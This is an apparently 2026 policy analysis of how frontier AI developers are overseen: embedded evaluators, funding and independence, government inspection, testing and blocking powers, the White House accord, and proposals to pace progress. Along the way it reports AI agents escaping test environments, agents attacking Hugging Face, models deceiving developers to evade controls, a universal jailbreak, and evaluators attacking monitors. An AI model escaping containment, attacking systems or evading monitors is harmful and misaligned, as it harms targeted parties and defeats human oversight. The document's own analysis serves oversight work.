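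Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

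Gyges is right about METR's authority, but legal powers don't guarantee good oversight either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, examiners had already identified many of its weaknesses, and 31 supervisory findings were still unresolved. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully recognized how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. An AI evaluator with the power to stop a training run could make the same mistakes, especially since AI companies change faster than banks.

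Embedded evaluators also have an advantage over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors gave depositors no comparable warning. Confidentiality is useful in banking because a bad report could start a run on a healthy bank, but AI companies face no obvious equivalent risk.

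Publication has had some effect. METR criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and by May 2026 it expected the company to revise the public version along lines they had discussed (METR, 2026). NPR reports that METR's later finding about the pace of Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it, which revealed flaws that the company could then fix. METR's work didn't stop a training run or a release, but it had more effect than Gyges's unqualified "no" suggests.

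For now, METR's role at Anthropic is closer to that of a well-informed reviewer than that of a bank supervisor. A reviewer may be enough for a company that has overlooked something and wants to know, but is much less useful when the company understands the danger and intends to go ahead anyway.

### Who pays the evaluators?

In many industries, companies pay their own auditors, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. METR avoids this conflict by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its work at OpenAI. The companies do supply computing power or free use of their models.

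Evaluators therefore have to find money elsewhere. In late 2025, METR was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year (METR, 2025). Donations remove one conflict of interest but make planning and hiring harder. The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't rule out payment by the companies, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds. A fund that several companies paid into under fixed rules might meet that condition, because no single company could cut off an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

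### Can evaluators afford to annoy a company?

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* is good evidence that this dependence matters. If the company ends the relationship, the evaluator loses its most interesting work and perhaps its influence, while the company can invite a less demanding evaluator.

Agreeing on terms and publishing them in advance helps, because a company then can't withdraw access early without breaking a public agreement. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Such disclosures show when a company has obstructed an evaluation, though not what the evaluator would otherwise have found. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

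Developers also worry that a court might order them to hand over what evaluators wrote. A court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to tell the developer about such demands and seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

An exit clause would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

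### Are there enough people to do this?

Few organizations can carry out these assessments, and Charnock and colleagues expect some of them to take staff away from research and pre-release tests to do so. Standard contracts and a company employee who arranges access would save time. Demand may eventually attract more people to the field, though companies want many of the same experts and can usually pay them more.

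Six people can't watch a frontier developer directly. If each of METR's staff at Anthropic read 10 flagged transcripts every working day, they would get through

6 × 10 × 5 = 300 a week

About 300 transcripts is six times as many as Anthropic's own reviewers read, but only 0.3 percent of the roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. The evaluators would probably achieve more by attacking the monitors or planting faults to see what gets missed, as METR did in March, because one flaw in how the system labels agents can matter more than thousands of individual transcripts.

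Access can't make up for weak methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Different organizations can cover different subjects, but at least two should sometimes examine the same question to show how much a conclusion depends on who reached it.

### Could evaluators leak the secrets?

An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security.

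METR (2026) limits who knows what by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

Having evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment reduces the risk further, because less information leaves the building. Evaluators will still remember what they learned, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A developer's own employees may be free to join a rival immediately, so they could pose a greater risk than an evaluator under such a rule.

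Some security measures also give the company power over its evaluators. A company that logs everything its evaluators open can see which problem they are close to finding. Transluce can send only people whom OpenAI approves, and their agreement allows OpenAI to screen staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If OpenAI rejected a critic on one of those grounds, Transluce could take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, but it couldn't send that person in while the committee was deciding.

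## What powers should governments have over frontier development?

Unlike embedded evaluators, a government can make a company answer questions, open its records or stop work, and can punish it if it refuses. People disagree about how much governments should use these powers.

The mildest power is the right to know what a company is doing. Stronger powers let officials inspect the work, require tests, or delay or block a model. Licensing is the strongest, because the company needs approval before it acts. As of December 2026, the European Union and the United States have some version of most of these powers, but few of the rules clearly cover internal deployment.

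| Power | Closest rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 is binding, RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Partly, since developers must assess the risks of internal use |
| To inspect | EU AI Act | Binding, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Disputed |
| To require tests | EU AI Act, US review framework | The EU rule is binding, the US framework is voluntary | Disputed in the EU; the US framework concerns models nearing release |
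| To delay or block | EU AI Act, US export controls | Binding | Only indirectly |
| To license | No formal rule, though US practice has come close | None | No |

### Being told

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

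The definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds count only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious known incident of the year.

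The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in within 11 minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

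OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, describes these two laws and a similar one in Illinois as evidence of an emerging consensus. There does seem to be one on disclosure, which is a small burden on developers and leaves every decision to them. But SB 53 gives officials no routine right to check whether a company's reports are complete.

### Inspecting

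The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

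Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first request documents from a model's provider. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. The provider can't dismiss these experts the way a company can dismiss evaluators it invited.

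The Commission may soon use these powers. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Their argument is stronger for the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, than for a model already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the EU's inspectors would have no authority over the stage of development at which the worst known incidents happened.

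An inspector also needs to know whom to question. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which OpenAI says US companies have signed. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that a provider must decide who oversees each serious risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the controls work. The provider must also give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. At OpenAI, the leaders handling a security incident didn't know what other staff had already found. A rule that gives somebody both the responsibility and the information could help, although a company can also assign these roles on paper without changing how it works.

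### Requiring tests

The US government tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to an arrangement at a meeting with officials at the White House.

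The administration decided not to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even the thresholds and the kinds of models covered are secret, and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that the push for answers continued in October. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which weapons the testers fear most. Those reasons don't apply to the threshold for a test. If the threshold is secret, companies can't tell whether the framework covers them, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

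Testers who have access may still not get enough time with the version that matters. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a way around those safeguards that works for many different requests.

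OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that the institute, which had found the flaw, could not properly test that final version. The safeguards may have been good, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A mandatory test would need to cover the version the company intends to release, and the company would have to resubmit the model after any important change.

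The institute also had no power to make OpenAI wait. Governments that rely only on voluntary arrangements may not even get access to a model. Transformer cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that helps protect the country's infrastructure from hackers, lacked access.

### Delaying and blocking

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a strong threat to a company that wants European customers, but a developer in California could give up the European market and keep using the model for its own research.

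On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which were meant for a different purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The 19-day withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier model when it wants to. But export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. They govern who may receive a technology, while many of the dangers come from what a model does inside the company that built it. US rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export, so officials could perhaps use them to interfere with a company's internal work. But the grounds would be the employee's nationality, which has little to do with whether the model is under control.

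Congress has considered more direct powers. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried and failed to get the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let officials block unsafe models and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It would also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

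### Licensing

A power to block and a licensing system can use the same tests and standards. But if officials do nothing, a company can go ahead under a power to block and must wait for approval under a licensing system.

The difference between blocking and licensing matters most when an agency is overworked. Suppose it has two teams and each review takes six weeks, so it can finish about 17 reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models, about 13 go ahead unexamined under a blocking system, while under a licensing system those models wait, including the safe ones.

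The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and no US or EU law requires a license to train a frontier model or use it internally. But Lawfare calls the American arrangement a licensing system in practice. A company that has just seen a rival lose two models for 19 days has good reason to ask officials before releasing its own. But it can't easily appeal an informal request to wait, and it doesn't know what it has to show for officials to agree.

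### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump met technology executives and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord has four layers:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
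- an internal team with enough authority to act on problems
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the company's compliance

The accord between the White House and major AI developers gives the government no new power. The text makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

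Companies can monitor each other to some extent, since they employ people who understand the technology and would willingly expose a rival. But they can't see inside each other's systems, and none can order another to stop. If a company publicly breaks its word, the Federal Trade Commission might also bring a claim against it for deceiving customers. Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

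The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

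The accord also leaves open who is fit to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is a good one, because companies that pick their own auditors can shop for lenient ones if no common standard applies. In the United States, accountants who audit public companies have to register with a body that inspects their work.

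Still, the accord goes beyond what most companies had in place, and it could cover internal deployment if companies apply the controls to every model they run. Because it includes dates, outsiders can check progress in the new year.

### The bill blocked the same day

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security.

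Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, so the bill's failure doesn't show that most senators opposed it. In an article published that day, another Republican, Josh Hawley, supported mandatory testing before deployment.

Cruz agreed that the risks deserve attention and said he was working on his own bill with senators from both parties. But he argued that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the differing state rules, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history couldn't be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price.

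Warner's bill had a gap that METR also identified in release tests. The board would have gotten access only when a company planned a release, so the company could have used a dangerous model internally for a year before the 45-day period began.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026 the leaders of both companies called for binding federal rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview settled the matter by showing that frontier models threaten cybersecurity, and he expects biological risks to follow soon.

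Amodei wants the government to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft. Qualified testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Amodei has since also called for developers to pace their work.

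OpenAI agrees that tests should be mandatory for the most capable models, but would let the developer decide whether to release a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office whose existing model evaluations are voluntary for developers, would run the tests. The developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them.

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
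|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private organizations it authorizes and inspects | CAISI before release, and certified assessors at regular intervals |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government blocks it | The developer |
| If tests run late | Not addressed | The developer can release without penalty |
| Internal use | Rules on the security of model weights, but blocking applies to deployment | Regular assessments of highly capable internal models and how the company monitors them |
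| State laws | Not addressed | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |

Amodei's plan is stricter about releasing models, while OpenAI's covers more of a company's internal development. Its regular assessments would include models that never go on sale, and it gives priority to measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. But OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, asks companies to report incidents involving "deployed models", which on an ordinary reading excludes an attack driven by an unreleased research model.

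The two plans would work better together. Assessors who visit regularly could find a danger during development, and an agency with the power to stop the work could act on it.

OpenAI also proposes a milder form of pressure, that federal agencies not use frontier systems nobody has evaluated. A government can usually change what it buys more easily than what companies may sell, but this won't influence a company that doesn't need the contract.

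### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is meant to oversee. One worry is that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply with them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations of this kind.

The worry has some basis. A hypothetical $20 million review would cost a company that earns $50 billion a year 0.04 percent of its revenue, and one that earns $500 million 4 percent. Delay also hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

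The usual reply is to set a high threshold, so that the rule applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. This exempts nearly every startup, because few can afford to train such a model. The threshold has to rise as computing gets cheaper, or the rule will gradually cover companies it was never meant for. A government could also pay for the reviews of smaller developers that cross the threshold. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so none of this depends on whether Amodei's motives are pure.

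Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and the evidence of this is more worrying. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies' leaders had drafted the accord's list of principles themselves. OpenAI's blueprint would require tests but let OpenAI ignore their results. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. Opponents of capture should therefore examine a company's proposed omissions from a law as closely as its proposed additions.

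### Does the government have enough experts?

Governments compete with AI companies and outside evaluators for the same few experts. An agency that hires too few of them to judge what it reviews will approve everything or delay everything.

OpenAI would build up CAISI before giving it new duties. Congress would make the agency permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly and pay competitively, and give it secure computers for classified tests. Experienced researchers could join for short terms. These steps are sensible, but if mandatory tests begin only once the agency is ready, anyone who opposes the tests could prevent them by keeping the agency small.

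The blueprint's deadline has the same weakness, because the developer may release its model when CAISI runs out of time or staff. In the earlier example of 30 models and 17 reviews, 13 models would be released untested, and a cut in the agency's budget would raise that number without any vote on safety. A better rule would let an agency that can't test every model choose the riskiest ones to test and extend their deadlines.

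Politics can also interfere with hiring. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then changed its mind after Burns had begun the process of joining. Hiring from the companies also risks capture, because an official who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to annoy it. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would help, but it would deter some candidates.

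Governments don't have to employ every expert themselves. Amodei's private testers would work under government inspection. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test models before deployment. Such a body could pay industry salaries. But the stockbrokers' regulator is effective partly because federal law makes most brokers join and a government commission supervises it. Without such a law, a company could leave an industry body if it disliked the body's verdict.

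### Can the law keep up?

AI changes faster than legislation. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission couldn't enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier report by the House's own AI task force, according to Duball. Amodei supports regulation but takes this problem seriously. Anthropic found that minor requirements in its own voluntary framework could take up most of the compliance work, while the framework left out some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its framework in a month, but legislatures usually need longer to change a law.

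This argument is strong against putting lists of tests into a statute, but much weaker against giving governments the power to require information and carry out inspections. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let an inspector read the logs, would have been as useful in 2024 as it is now. Legislators could write those duties into law and let an agency update the tests. If the law expired after, say, three years, they would have to review the whole arrangement.

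The length of individual reviews also matters. Major models appear about every 110 days by one estimate, so a 45-day review would take up about 41 percent of the gap between them. The delay would be shorter if the agency tested a model while the company ran its own final checks. But the model might then change during the review, as happened with GPT-5.5, which could make the verdict less reliable. An agency could reduce this tradeoff by following a model throughout its development instead of first examining it at the end.

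### Could officials abuse the power?

An agency that can update its own tests can also change them for reasons unrelated to safety. A government could use safety as a pretext to punish a company that criticized it, help a friend's company, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

American companies already have grounds for concern. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, a designation Anthropic has challenged in court. Transformer reports that the NSA was using an Anthropic model despite the label. Officials may have had good reasons for the designation that they couldn't disclose, but outsiders will find it hard to see why a company should be too risky for one part of the government and useful to another.

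Amodei would limit the power to block to the four named risks, tie it to an outside assessment, and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Cruz takes a somewhat similar position in preferring judges. A law could also require officials to publish their standards in advance and give written reasons, sharing secret details only with a court.

The June withdrawal weakens the argument that refusing to pass a law keeps this power out of officials' hands. Officials used it without such a law, under export rules that set no safety standard for models. A well-drafted law could limit how they use it, if it also stops them from falling back on the export rules when the new ones are inconvenient.

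Emergencies are the hardest case, because a company might need to stop within hours and a court might take weeks. One solution is to let officials order an immediate halt that expires unless a judge extends it. With a 14-day limit, the government would have needed a judge's approval to keep Anthropic's models offline after June 26, five days before they came back. Officials could use the same order to stop a training run or agents working inside a company, where waiting for a planned release would be too late.

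## Should AI progress be slowed so that oversight can keep up?

An emergency order can stop one company for a few days. Pacing would last much longer: developers would deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. The case for it has four steps:

1. Capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to check them.
2. Developers would use extra time to improve the checks.
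3. No company can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.
4. Companies, and eventually countries, therefore have to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so.

### Does each step hold?

The evidence that AI capabilities are outpacing oversight is good but incomplete. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and UK AISI found that recent models are harder to monitor. But Brinsa notes that most but not all of the METR staff involved shared METR's judgment, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. There is also no common unit for measuring capabilities and oversight, so nobody can say how large the gap between them is.

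Whether extra time would improve the checks depends on what people do with it. Suppose good monitoring would take today's safety teams three years to build, and dangerous capabilities are one year away. Both figures are invented. The work the teams finish in time is

staffing × (time left + delay)

A six-month delay alone gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 years of work, and doubling the staff alone gives 2 × 1 = 2 years. Doing both gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 years, which is just enough. This estimate is optimistic because doubling a team rarely doubles its output, and some problems may appear only in more capable models.

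The third step is too strong. Anthropic has delayed a model and OpenAI has paused some training, both without waiting for anyone else. But according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could probably slow down for weeks without losing its lead, but it would probably lose it if it slowed down for a year while the others carried on.

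Long delays require coordination, but short ones do not. Verification matters because a company that secretly kept going while its rivals waited would gain the most.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow frontier development as it becomes automated, including technical methods and forms of governance.

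They wanted society to have the option of slowing AI progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no speed, threshold or date. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature could therefore sign without contradiction.

The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some went further than the statement in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

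The signatories know the technology well, and many would probably earn more if it advanced quickly, which makes their request more credible. But they chose to sign, so the statement doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's plan

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a new developer, xAI, the same year.

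In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time, and because studying the models of that time would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Those models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

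This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about governance. Even without a dangerous model to study, governments could have spent 2023 hiring experts, drafting inspection powers and working out how to verify an agreement. In their statement three years later, the employees complained that the world still lacked these tools.

Amodei changed his mind because of how much AI had sped up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little economic harm, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

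His September plan has three parts, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** They would check whether each company keeps its commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

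ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the global agreements Amodei has in mind. He thinks the easiest to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

### Who agreed?

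Several rivals backed Amodei within days. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and welcomed federal safety standards. According to ABC News, he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before working on safety. Musk also said development needs to slow down. Parekh lists Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed within hours. Hassabis had earlier been open to a pause if it applied to everyone.

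Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed. His company sells the chips developers use for training, so it would probably lose business in a slowdown, though that doesn't make him wrong. President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax".

Agreement in principle committed these leaders to very little, because the September plan did not say how fast would be too fast.

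### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei (2026) offered a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation and describing steps Anthropic was already taking. The table combines his proposals with details from Parekh and from *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic is doing |
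|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishing risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block releases and internal training | Inviting outside testers, who can't block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Hosting METR's staff |
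| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Waiting 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | Delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They go further than Amodei's June proposals, under which the government could block a model's deployment but not its training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

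Congress may be more receptive in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control the House and the Senate from January and that their leaders have called for legislation. President Trump could still veto a bill.

### How would the speed limit work?

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and nobody proposes to ban that. At the other extreme, models would build their successors without any person intervening or understanding the work. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei distinguishes the two.

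A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones would trigger a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which the developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier and starts when training ends. During that wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

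If major models appear about every 110 days, a 14-day wait would take up 13 percent of the time between them, and a 90-day wait would take up 82 percent. Research would continue during either wait, because agents running on the previous model could keep working.

Lawmakers would still have to define "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a developer could release a series of small improvements without triggering the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. Boeing's regulators had no such rule when they assessed changes to the 737 MAX one at a time.

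annawang would also start the clock in a way that outsiders can check. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, a short code computed from its exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one that had waited, without ever holding the weights. The wait could begin at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

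Under this version, the developer could continue training during the wait. If the law stopped training too, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep finding better methods during the pause and could apply them all at once when training resumed, so capability might jump suddenly.

The hardest boundary to draw is between safety research and capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company could honestly describe the same project as either. Someone outside the company would have to settle such cases, or the exemption for safety work could become very large.

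### What should a limit measure?

A pause of fixed length ends whether or not oversight has improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an alternative proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each developer would commit not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The usual measure is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. If p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then

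loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures. The last column below converts them into a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the small pieces of text that models read.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
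|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do. The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026, which supports the claim that progress is accelerating.

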